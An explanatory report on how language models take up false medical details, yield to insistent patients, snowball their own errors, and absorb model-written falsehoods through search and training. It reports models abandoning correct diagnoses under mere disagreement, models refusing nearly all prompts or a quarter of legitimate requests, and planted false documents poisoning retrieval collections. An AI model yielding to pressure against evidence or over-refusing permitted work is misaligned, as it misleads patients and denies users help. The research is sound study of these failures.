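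GPT-5 could therefore avoid endorsing almost all of the invented details, but usually didn't unless the prompt encouraged doubt. This problem is different from a lack of medical knowledge and easier to fix. However, a model that rejected every unfamiliar term would also score well on this test. Researchers would have to include vignettes with real but very rare conditions, and count how often the model rejects those, to find out whether the caution makes it more accurate or just more likely to reject unfamiliar terms.

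The vignettes are also somewhat artificial. The 2026 review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classifies the 2025 test as not mimicking real-world use, because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. Medical Economics lists ways a false detail could enter a prompt by accident, including a typing error, a misheard symptom and an old mistake copied forward in a patient's record. These accidents seldom produce a nonexistent disease. More often they would add a real drug or test that the patient never had, which a model has no way to recognise as false.

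### Hospital notes, Reddit posts and vignettes

A larger study by Omar and others, published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026, asked models directly whether a text contained false medical information. Medical Brief's *AI medical diagnoses may include fake health info* reproduces its abstract. The researchers tested 20 models on false claims from three sources, first in a neutral prompt and then in ten versions that each added a type of bad argument. With 158,000 neutral prompts, the eleven versions come to about 1.7 million prompts. The models answered two questions about each, one on false information and one on faulty reasoning, which accounts for the study's total of more than 3.4 million.

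| Source of the false claim | Neutral prompts | Accepted as true | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added | 100,000 | 46,108 | 46.1% |
| Social media posts | 28,000 | 2,479 | 8.9% |
| Vignettes written for the study | 30,000 | 1,521 | 5.1% |
| All | 158,000 | 50,108 | 31.7% |

The abstract doesn't give the figures for vignettes, but they can be calculated by subtraction. News reports mostly quoted the overall rate of 32%, which depends heavily on how many prompts came from each source. Hospital notes accounted for 63% of the prompts and 92% of the acceptances. If the three sources had been weighted equally, the overall rate would have been 20%.

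The hospital notes and social media posts contained different false claims, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the methods. The social media set contained 140 posts with widespread health rumours, such as that mammography causes breast cancer. For the hospital notes, two doctors made up recommendations, such as drinking cold milk to soothe a bleeding oesophagus or avoiding citrus fruit before a laboratory test. Science-Based Medicine, a website that criticises dubious medical claims, instead describes the notes and posts as containing the same false claims in different styles.

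Training data probably contains many corrections of the mammography rumour but none of a recommendation that a doctor has just invented. The invented recommendations also sound milder. So the gap between 46% and 9% could come from the claims' content rather than their style. To separate the two, researchers could write each claim both as a discharge note and as a Reddit post. The low rate for vignettes, which doctors had checked for realism too, also suggests that clinical wording isn't enough by itself to produce a high rate.

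The 5% for vignettes is much lower than the 66% in the 2025 test, which also used 300 vignettes. The task differed, and the models and invented details may have too. The prompt in the Lancet study included an instruction to look for errors, whereas the default prompt in 2025 gave the model no reason to suspect one. GPT-4o, which was in both studies, accepted 53% of the false details in 2025 and 10.6% in the Lancet study. Asking a chatbot for a diagnosis or a summary is more like the 2025 test.

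### Arguments that made models more or less suspicious

The ten added arguments were *fallacies*, common patterns of faulty reasoning. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, gives the wording of three:

| Added argument | What the prompt added | Accepted as true | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 31.7% | |
| Appeal to popularity | Many people support the statement | 11.9% | −19.8 points |
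| Slippery slope | Ignoring the statement could have serious medical consequences | 33.9% | +2.2 points |
| Appeal to authority | An experienced senior clinician confirms the statement | 34.6% | +2.9 points |

The other seven, including appeals to emotion and circular reasoning, either lowered the overall rate or didn't change it significantly. The effects varied somewhat by source. Authority and slippery-slope arguments raised acceptance of the hospital notes but made no real difference to the social media posts. For vignettes, the appeal to authority raised acceptance, and circular reasoning raised it slightly.

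The appeal to popularity had a much larger effect than the appeal to authority, which got the most attention. With the appeal to popularity, the overall rate was 11.9%, or about 18,800 acceptances. Even if all of these came from hospital notes, the rate for the notes would have dropped from 46% to below 19%, so one sentence about popular support removed more than half of whatever advantage the notes had.

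Every prompt in the study contained a false claim, so anything that made a model reject more claims improved its score. The drop therefore doesn't show that the models were checking claims more carefully. When asked whether the neutral prompts contained a fallacy, some models wrongly reported one up to 62% of the time, according to Science-Based Medicine. The medical model MediPhi accepted 0% of the false claims because it refused to answer almost every prompt.

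Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%. One exception was gpt-oss-20B, a mid-sized OpenAI model, which had the lowest rate of any model that gave usable answers.

### Trust in the prompt, agreement and professional style

Researchers have suggested that a model may accept a false detail because it relies more on its context than on what it learned in training, because it is agreeing with the user, or because it treats professional wording as a sign of reliability.

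A model is usually right to rely on its context. If a retrieved page reports yesterday's election result, a chatbot should rely on the page over training data that end a year earlier. Users also know more about their own symptoms than the model does. But this reliance also leads a model to accept a false detail, especially if nothing it learned in training contradicts it.

A model that relies on its context in this way should be least susceptible to falsehoods on familiar subjects. In September 2026, the University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* reported this pattern in a test of seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long conversations with repeated false statements, all seven were more likely to accept falsehoods on obscure topics. GPT-3.5 was the most susceptible and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least.

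But knowledge doesn't always protect a model. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. The models could match these names almost perfectly. The researchers then asked them to write a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead, which makes no sense because the two are the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each wrote all 50 letters.

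When the prompt said the model was allowed to refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 of the 50 requests and GPT-4o refused 31. This permission contained no medical information, so the models must have been writing many of the letters because they were asked to, not because they lacked the relevant knowledge. When the prompt also told them to recall how the two names were related, each model refused 47 requests and explained why.

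Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of such refusals also raised its refusal rate for similar requests about cancer drugs from 12% to 100%, although it gave the correct reason only 79% of the time. The fine-tuned model complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests, such as one for a notice about a real drug recall. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance, but refusing a quarter of legitimate requests might be too many for a hospital that uses the model to write safety notices.

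### What happens when a patient disagrees

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, separated agreement from trust in the prompt more directly. They mention a New York Times report of an AI convincing Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, that he had a rare complication. He refused the treatment his oncologist recommended, and by the time he relented it was too late to save him.

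The experiment used 1,391 medical cases and nine models, and went as follows:

1. A model reads a patient's account of their symptoms and lists its five likeliest diagnoses in order.
2. A second model, playing the patient, says that it believes it has some other disease. It adds no symptoms or test results.
3. The patient repeats the belief, more insistently, over two further turns, and the first model updates its list each time.
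4. The researchers check whether the patient's belief has moved to the top of the list.

The patient's belief could be a close alternative to the right diagnosis, a real but unrelated disease, or an invented one such as "Vorliera syndrome". On average, the models adopted a close alternative 32.1% of the time. When the disease was invented, Google's Gemma-3-27B adopted it in 50.0% of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The free versions of ChatGPT and Claude used GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 when the researchers ran the test.

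Those low rates don't show that OpenAI fixed the problem Omar and others found in GPT-5. Manoranjan and colleagues count an invented disease only if it becomes the leading diagnosis, so a model could describe Vorliera syndrome as real, rank it second and still pass. GPT-5.6 Luna also changed its leading diagnosis in 24.0% of these conversations, almost always to something other than the invented disease.

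Four of the seven open-weight models adopted an invented disease more often than a real, unrelated one. This is consistent with models relying on the prompt when they lack information about a topic. A model that has information about gallstones can use it to recognize that they don't fit a heart patient's symptoms, but it has no information that could rule out the invented Vorliera syndrome.

In two control conditions, the patient never named a disease. Most models seldom changed their diagnosis when the patient asked a neutral follow-up question. When the patient instead expressed only mild doubt, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. The doubting patient made no false claim for the models to trust, so they were giving way to the disagreement itself.

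The models dropped even diagnoses they had rated as most certain. MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma with medical training, dropped 1.9% of its top-rated diagnoses after a neutral question and 26.7% after mild doubt. Llama-3.1-8B dropped 93.5% after mild doubt. Revising their diagnoses lowered the models' accuracy on medical licensing exam questions by 11 to 32 points when the patient proposed a close alternative. Revising a diagnosis can still be sensible when a patient objects, since the patient may know something they haven't mentioned.

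MedGemma adopted invented diseases about half as often as the Gemma model it was built from (26.2% against 50.0%), although the Lancet study found that medically trained models did worse than general ones. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, also found that medical models did worse, in a comparison of seven general models with four medical ones. Medical models are often smaller or older than the leading general ones, which may explain their poor results better than the medical training does.

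### Whether a forged document looks reliable

If a professional appearance convinces a model, a doctor's prescription should persuade it more than a user's unsupported claim. Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* with four models that can read medical images. In one conversation, a model correctly answers that both kidneys are visible in a CT scan. The user insists they aren't and attaches a fake prescription with "No" in the diagnosis field. The scan stays in the context, so the model can still check it.

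The prescription had opposite effects on two models from the same company. When the user insisted without claiming any authority, it raised the share of correct answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned from 45.9% to 89.6%. It lowered that share for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 77.7% to 50.9% when the user cited specialists. Professional style therefore isn't a general explanation, although the prescription was crude and used placeholder names, and a convincing forgery might have worked on both models.

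Claims of authority in the user's own words were more consistently persuasive. Without any document, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned about 46% of its correct answers when the user merely insisted and 91% when the user cited a radiologist and then hospital boards. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 60% and 78%. These effects are far larger than the 2.9 points in the Lancet study, but that study added one sentence to the prompt, while Ahmed and colleagues kept up the pressure for up to ten turns.

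The models' explanations provide the best evidence that a model can adopt a user's answer without treating the user's document as evidence. In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the prescription as evidence while still giving the correct answer, and in 40% of these it later switched to the user's answer. Sometimes a model did both in one reply. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, wrote that the prescription didn't change what the scan showed, but still answered "No".

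Sustained pressure can also produce inconsistent answers rather than a lasting change. In the University of Arizona's test, some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement in one conversation. If the statement had simply replaced what the model knew, the model would probably have kept accepting it. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably interpret its replies.

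Of the three explanations, agreement with the user therefore has the strongest support in conversations where the user pushes back. Trust in the prompt better explains the 2025 vignettes, where nobody argued and the false detail was one item in a patient's history. Agreement with the user can't fully explain those results. Professional style has the weakest support, because the hospital notes differed from the other sources in content as well as style.

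### Should accepting a false premise count as hallucination?

Repeating a false detail from a prompt should count as hallucination under the definition that Kim, Jeong and colleagues use, which covers any output that could alter a clinical decision and is either factually incorrect or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence. *AI chatbots not yet ready for clinical use*, from 2023, instead defines hallucination as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the prompt, and lists "falsehood mimicry" as a separate problem. Under that definition, a model that repeats Casper-Lew Syndrome from a vignette hasn't hallucinated, because it has been faithful to its prompt.

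The disagreement matters most for summaries. Suppose a doctor asks for a summary of a discharge note that recommends cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus. Leaving out the milk would make the summary unfaithful and could hide a dangerous mistake from the doctor, who could correct it. But the summary would be false if it recommended cold milk as the model's own advice. The best summary says that the note recommends cold milk and adds that this isn't a recognised treatment.

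Repeating a premise therefore counts as hallucination only when the model itself asserts the premise. Elaboration is easier to classify. If the summary added that the milk should be full-fat and that the patient should drink it twice a day, those details would be unfaithful to the note and medically unsupported, so they would be hallucinations under either definition. This is a good reason to report the rates of repetition and elaboration separately, which neither the 2025 study nor the follow-up on GPT-5 does.

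In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) designed a test of 100 questions about orthodontics. Of these, 45 name something that doesn't exist, so any substantive detail a model adds about it must be unsupported. They also sort errors by severity, because a made-up treatment protocol could change what a dentist does to a patient, while a made-up citation probably wouldn't.

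### When a model builds on its own mistake

A chatbot can also introduce the false detail itself. Its own words become part of its context as it writes, so an early mistake can lead to others. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes this effect in tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections.

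In one example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not a prime number and explained that it equals 13 times 745. In fact 9677 is prime, and 13 times 745 is 9685. The model had answered "No" before doing any arithmetic, then produced a false multiplication to support that answer. When asked about such false explanations separately, GPT-4 identified 87% of them as wrong and ChatGPT identified 67%. The models could detect most of these errors but made them anyway to support what they had already written.

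This kind of error usually starts when a model commits to an answer before working through the problem, and many newer models can do that work first. Kim, Jeong and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced medical hallucinations in 86.4% of their comparisons. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 87.6% to over 97%. But the reasoning can also go wrong early. Doctors who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than to missing knowledge.

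Even when a newer model has to answer first, its explanation doesn't always support a wrong answer. Ahmed and colleagues required a yes or no followed by one sentence of reasoning, the same order that caused problems in 2023. In one reply, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the user's wrong answer, "No", but then explained that the scan clearly showed both kidneys, instead of inventing a missing kidney as a snowballing model would have.

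Models differ widely in how often they recover from a mistake. Ahmed and colleagues also tested questions that a model had answered wrongly from the start, with a user who kept insisting on the same wrong answer. Qwen3-VL-8B switched to the right answer 47% of the time without the fake prescription and 70% with it. The other three models did so only 7% to 21% of the time.

In the University of Arizona's test, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of their errors when given a second chance. But a second chance also hints that the first answer was wrong, and the models in Manoranjan and colleagues' experiment often abandoned correct diagnoses after a similar hint. Offering a second chance after correct answers too would show whether a model had recognised its mistake or was only yielding to the prompt again.

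## Models that read or train on other models' errors

A chatbot's mistake can mislead it later in the same conversation. The mistake can also reach another model if someone publishes it and that model finds it through search or learns it in training. That would be a complete loop from one model's error to another's, unlike the spread of bixonimania, which began with people making it up.

### Adding model-written passages to a search collection

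*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (Pan et al., 2023) is an early test of the search route. Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write passages, added them to the text that question-answering systems search, and measured how much the systems' accuracy fell. They used 1,500 questions that Wikipedia can answer and 1,534 about Covid-19 news from 2020.

Each system paired a search program, which picked out passages, with a language model, the reader, which answered from them. The two search programs were BM25, which matches words, and DPR, a neural network that matches meanings. The two readers were GPT-3.5 itself and a smaller model called FiD. The ranges in the table cover all four combinations.

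| Instruction to GPT-3.5 | Relative fall in accuracy, Wikipedia questions | Relative fall in accuracy, Covid questions |
|---|---|---|
| Write a background document that answers the question | 0–6% | 15–39% |
| Write a document that supports a given false answer | 15–20% | 33–59% |
| Edit a real article so that it supports the false answer | 14–32% | 18–25% |
| Restate the false answer in ten ways | 36–87% | 50–74% |

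Only the background documents test unintentional hallucination, since nobody asked GPT-3.5 to write anything false in them. In one, GPT-3.5 wrote that Anthony Fauci would be satisfied with a Covid vaccine that was at least 50% effective, although he had hoped for 70% to 75%. GPT-3.5 probably fabricated that claim, and a reader that answered "50%" would be repeating it. For the other three instructions, GPT-3.5 made up a false answer on request and then restated or elaborated on it.

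The best system for the Wikipedia questions got 49.7% right before the team added the background documents and 47.4% afterwards. One system's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 28.3%. The documents were often correct and could help a reader as well as mislead it, so these results show the net effect of model-written text, not the effect of its errors alone.

Accuracy fell more on the Covid questions than on the Wikipedia ones, although fewer of the background documents reached the reader. When DPR searched and GPT-3.5 read the top ten passages, at least one background document was among the ten for 63% of the Wikipedia questions but only 25% of the Covid ones. Accuracy fell by 6% on the Wikipedia questions and by 18% on the Covid ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 knew less about the news than about the contents of Wikipedia, so it would have written more false passages. The news collection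 also had fewer good passages to retrieve instead. A search for 100 passages found the right answer for 83% of the Wikipedia questions and 58% of the Covid ones.

The added passages made up at most about 0.1% of either collection, but GPT-3.5 had written one document for every test question, so a search for the answer was likely to find that document. The team also never put the systems' wrong answers back into the collection to see whether other systems would repeat them.

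### Which defences helped

Pan and colleagues tried four defences against the deliberately false passages:

- **Detecting model-written text.** A detector trained on passages from the same experiment ranked a model-written passage above a human-written one at least 91% of the time. A detector trained on other GPT-3 text managed only 51% to 65%, where 50% is a coin toss.
- **Warning the reader.** A prompt saying that some passages might be misleading raised accuracy by 8% for documents supporting a false answer, made no difference for restated answers and lowered accuracy by 7% for edited articles.
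- **Voting.** Five readers each saw ten different passages, and the most common answer won. This recovered between a third and a half of the lost accuracy, but it costs five times as much to run.
- **Reading more passages.** This made almost no difference, probably because readers rely on the few passages that best match the question.

The team didn't test the detector, the warning or the voting on the background documents, so how well they work against unintentional errors is unknown. A detector of this kind identifies who wrote a passage, not whether it is true, so it would remove the correct background documents along with the false ones.

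Search programs have improved since 2023, and how often they return false answers depends heavily on the program. BM25 put at least one restated false answer in its top ten for 97% of the Wikipedia questions, compared with 49% for DPR. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) found a similar weakness in experiments with adversarial text. BM25 let through about 19% of harmful content, while search programs that use a language model to rank results suppressed more of it. The researchers expect polished AI-written pages to crowd out other sources first, and low-quality or malicious pages to get in afterwards.

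*RAG Collapse* (2026) reports a problem in newer models too. In simulations with GPT-5.2 Chat, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, responses "collapse" when a model retrieves articles it wrote. The researchers leave the case of one model reading another's articles for later work.

### How much AI-written text chatbots read

Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) describes the company Graphite's analysis of 65,000 web addresses, which found that AI-written articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024 and that the two have stayed roughly equal since.

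Chatbots seem to cite AI-written pages less often than that. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four chatbots with web search 712 questions from real users about politics, health and the environment. Of the 19,154 cited pages they could read, the AI-text detector Pangram classified about 16% as AI-written.

| Chatbot | Share of cited pages that Pangram classified as AI-written |
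|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

ChatGPT's figure is probably too low, because it is a share of all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those the researchers couldn't read. The overall figure may also be too low, because Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, though it made no errors on 200 human-written texts. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. That is still well below half, which suggests that search favours human-written pages, though the two studies used different detectors and different kinds of pages.

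An AI-written page can be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check the pages for errors. Some were on PubMed Central, where scientists may only have used a model to correct their English. Another 28 were on factually.co, a self-described "AI-powered research tool" with the line "Accuracy is hard" on its homepage. The audit shows that chatbots regularly use other models' writing, but not how many errors they take from it.

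### Has a model's invention come back as a source?

Models put fabrications on public web pages. Techdirt's *Hallucinations* lists five nonexistent employees of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whom a site called News-USA Today quoted as experts within two months in 2026. A chatbot that searched for their views could find the invented quotations, but Techdirt doesn't report that any chatbot has repeated them.

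AI companies' crawlers also collect AI-written pages on a large scale. In *I built a 60,000 page AI website for $10*, Metehan Yesilyurt describes using a small OpenAI model to generate a site full of statistics in under half an hour. OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, then made 30,000 requests to the site in 12 hours, although it was new and no other site linked to it. Developers filter what they collect, so a crawled page is not necessarily used for training.

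A test by Lily Ray, who worked with Germain on his hot-dog experiment, comes closer to a full loop. One model wrote the text and another repeated it, although Ray chose the falsehood herself. She recounts in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* that in January 2026 she posted an AI-generated article about a Google Search update that never happened. The article said Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews were repeating the story.

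Some planted claims spread more easily than others. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers mostly did not get this result with posts on other topics. This may be because an invented concept is a data void, a topic on which little or no other information exists.

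Some errors in the 2026 voter guides may be complete loops, since Wilkins blamed AI-generated websites for most of them. Models could also pick up invented references from Google Scholar's records. Taha Yasseri, in Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia and the Risks of Invented Knowledge*, warns that citing Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia, could reinforce its errors. None of these accounts traces a single claim from the model that invented it to a second model that repeated it. That would require dated copies of the first model's output, the published page and the second model's answer.

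### Training on the previous model's text

The training route has had more attention from theorists. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of models, each on text that the previous one had written:

1. They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles.
2. They gave the trained model 64-token passages and had it write the next 64 tokens of each, until they had as much artificial text as there was in the original collection.
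3. They trained the next model on the artificial text, had it write a new collection, and repeated the process.

The results are measured in *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between for each next token, so lower is better. The model trained on real articles scored 34. Later generations that saw no original text scored about 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. The models with original text also trained for twice as long, so the original text may not account for the whole difference.

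The researchers call this decline *model collapse*. In its early stage a model loses rare patterns, and in its late stage its output has little variety and barely resembles the original text. Chance alone can cause the early stage. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in 10,000, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 sentences. The probability that none of them contains the fact is

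(1 − 1/10,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 37%.

If that happens, the next model isn't trained on the fact and can't pass it on. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proved for a simple model of this process that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it appeared at the start. A word with 100 appearances should last about ten times as many generations as a word with ten.

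Sample outputs from the experiment illustrate collapse. The researchers gave each generation the same passage about medieval church towers to continue. The first model wrote muddled sentences about architecture, and the next one mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and generation 9 wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The basilica and the coloured jackrabbits look like fabrications. But the later samples don't mention the basilica, so they aren't evidence that one model passed a specific false claim to the next.

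### What happens if developers keep the original text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that such experiments throw away most or all of the old data at each step. Developers usually add new text to what they already have. For example, Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

Researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories, then used stories written by each generation of models to train the next. The error on held-out stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. The extra data didn't fully explain this difference, because models trained on equally large collections of only model-written stories still got worse, though more slowly.

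The researchers also proved a version of this result for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then generates the data for the next model. Under their assumptions, the expected error of generation *n* is

replacing the data: *E*<sub>*n*</sub> = *c* × *n*

keeping all the data: *E*<sub>*n*</sub> = *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>) ≤ *c* × π<sup>2</sup>/6.

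The constant *c* is the first model's error, *σ*<sup>2</sup>*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1), where *σ*<sup>2</sup> is the amount of noise, *d* is the number of input variables and *T* is the number of data points that each generation adds. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first model's if the data are replaced and 1.55 times if they are kept. After 100 generations, it is 100 times if they are replaced and 1.63 times if they are kept. Keeping the data limits the error because the tenth batch, for example, makes up only a tenth of the collection, and squaring reduces its contribution to the error to a hundredth.

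The damage is therefore bounded but not zero. In the same proof, noise in the original data shifts the hundredth model as much as the first. A mistake in the original text would persist in the same way if it behaved like that noise.

The bound may not hold for every kind of model. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generates pictures of faces, its error rose slowly even though they kept all the data, and details such as glasses disappeared. These experiments also follow one model and its successors, while real training data mix text from several companies' models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines that situation.

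### Losing rare facts is not learning false ones

Neither set of experiments measured whether models become more likely to repeat a specific false claim, such as "Edison invented the light bulb". That is a different effect from model collapse, in which rare patterns disappear. The experiments with children's stories couldn't have tested it, because the stories contain few facts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also written all of the stories, so even the "original" data came from models.

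Collapse could limit the spread of a model's fabrications. A fabricated claim that appears on one web page is a rare pattern, so recursive training would tend to lose it early, while a popular myth would last much longer. But losing rare true facts could also cause more fabrication, because a model that has lost someone's birthday may guess one.

A direct test would insert a few recognisable false claims into the first generation's text, some once and others thousands of times, and count how often each appears in later generations. It would also have to record any new false claims, to distinguish repetition from fabrication and elaboration.

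### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how much a loop could matter. The numbers below are made up for illustration and are not estimates. Let

- *a* be the share of new text that AI writes,
- *e*<sub>0</sub> the share of human-written statements that are false,
- *h* the share of AI-written statements that a model fabricates, and
- *r* the rate at which models pass on falsehoods from the text they read.

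If a share *x* of existing statements is false, the false share of the next round of text is

(1 − *a*)*e*<sub>0</sub> + *a*(*h* + *rx*).

The share stops changing when the next round has the same value as the last, which happens at

*x* = ((1 − *a*)*e*<sub>0</sub> + *ah*)/(1 − *ar*).

The table uses *e*<sub>0</sub> = 5% and *h* = 3%. The middle columns show where the false statements come from, in percentage points.

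| *a* | *r* | Human errors | New fabrications | Passed on by models | Total false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 5.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 7.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 13.6 | 16.8% |

Without AI, 5% of statements would be false. If AI writes half of new text and *r* is 0.6, that share rises only to 5.7%. If AI writes 90% of new text and *r* is 0.9, it eventually reaches 16.8%, and about four-fifths of the false statements are ones that models passed on. In that case, the share rises from 5% to 7.3% after one round and to 15.4% after ten.

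In the top row, AI makes the text slightly more accurate than people would alone. Rearranging the formula shows that AI raises the false share only if *h* is greater than *e*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *r*). This threshold is 3.5% when *r* is 0.3 and 2% when *r* is 0.6. The amount of AI-written text affects the size of the rise or fall but not the threshold.

Graphite's analysis supports setting *a* at about 0.5 if *a* covers all new articles. If *a* covers only the text that chatbots read, the 16% of cited pages is a better guide, and with *r* at 0.6 the false share would be about 5.2%. *h* is less certain. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports that one in nine claims in Google's summaries were not supported by the sources cited. An unsupported claim can still be true, so one in nine is probably too high for *h*. If all of those claims were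 fabrications, the false share would rise from 5.7% to 11.5%.

The least certain value is *r*. NewsGuard's rate of about 28% for January 2026 is a poor estimate of it, because the audits include malicious prompts. The invented concept that Southern describes suggests that *r* is high in data voids and low elsewhere, so a single average hides most of the variation. Elaboration would raise *r*, because a model that reads one false statement may write several.

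The formula also assumes that *a*, *h* and *r* stay constant, that models read a typical sample of the latest round of text, and that *r* already reflects any correction or removal of false pages. If models read all the earlier text as well, the share would settle at the same level but more slowly.

Its least realistic assumption is that human writers don't copy the models. Researchers have published references that chatbots invented, and people share chatbot answers online. If AI wrote half of new text and people passed on falsehoods at a rate of 0.3, half the models' rate of 0.6, the false share would settle at 7.3%, compared with 5.7% if people passed on none.

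## How researchers tell repeated falsehoods from invented ones

The calculation above counts new fabrications separately from falsehoods that models repeat, but a false answer doesn't show which kind it is. Zhao and colleagues subtracted a baseline to count invented references, a method that doesn't identify which references were invented. To find out where a particular answer came from, a researcher has to change something and ask the model again.

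Suppose a chatbot with web search says that a US senator graduated from Yale, when she actually went to Ohio State. A researcher can remove the page or premise that might have supplied the error, reword the question, tell the model it can say it doesn't know, and finally search the training text.

### Taking away the page or the premise

Suppose a chatbot answers Yale when the correct answer is Ohio State, and one of the web pages it retrieved says Yale. The researcher first asks again with web search switched off. If the chatbot now says Ohio State, it was probably repeating that page. If it still says Yale, the page wasn't necessary for the error, but it could still have been enough to cause it, because the training data may contain the same mistake.

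The same test works for a false premise in a question. "Why did the senator choose Yale?" contains the false claim, while "Where did the senator study?" doesn't. If only the first question leads to an answer about Yale, the model took the claim from the prompt, and any reasons it gave for her choice were its own additions.

Repeating the question once without the page isn't enough, because answers also vary by chance. If a model's answer is Yale half the time without the page, removing the page has an even chance of seeming to fix the error. Asking ten times with the page and ten times without it gives a better comparison. A drop from ten Yale answers to two would be good evidence that the page mattered, but a drop from seven to five wouldn't.

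Switching off search also removes the accurate pages. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) compared models' answers to the same questions with and without passages from Wikipedia. The passages made more answers consistently correct, but many errors that had been the same every time now changed with the question's wording, because different wordings retrieved different documents. A cleaner test would remove only the page about Yale from the search results, but usually only the company that runs the chatbot can do that.

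### Rewording the question

If the chatbot still says Yale without search, the researcher rewords the question about ten times without adding any hints. Kim and colleagues sort wrong answers by what happens next. They vary the wording of the question, the instructions and the randomness with which the model picks words, and use three labels:

- *Semantic illusion*: at least one version gets the right answer. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People say "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.
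- *Expressed uncertainty*: no version gets the right answer, but in at least one the model says it isn't sure or doesn't know.
- *Confabulation*: every version gets a confident wrong answer.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations in this scheme. Ten rewordings produce nearly the same labels as thirty, with agreement of about 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Further rewordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit on the true share.

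One right answer is a low bar. For the typical semantic illusion, Google's Gemma 3 got only 17% of the rewordings right, and Meta's Llama 3.1 got 13%. Some of those right answers could be lucky guesses. If a model picks at random among ten plausible colleges, the probability that at least one of ten answers is right is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%.

For a birthday, the probability is 1 − (364/365)<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%. So a model with no information about either fact would usually get the label "semantic illusion" for the college and "confabulation" for the birthday.

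The confabulation label also doesn't identify an error's cause. A model may have learned from thousands of pages that Edison invented the light bulb, or it may never have seen the birthday it is asked for. Rewording the question probably won't correct either answer, although the model is repeating the first falsehood and inventing the second. Kim and colleagues suggest that confabulations come from missing or inaccessible knowledge, which fits the birthday error better than the Edison one.

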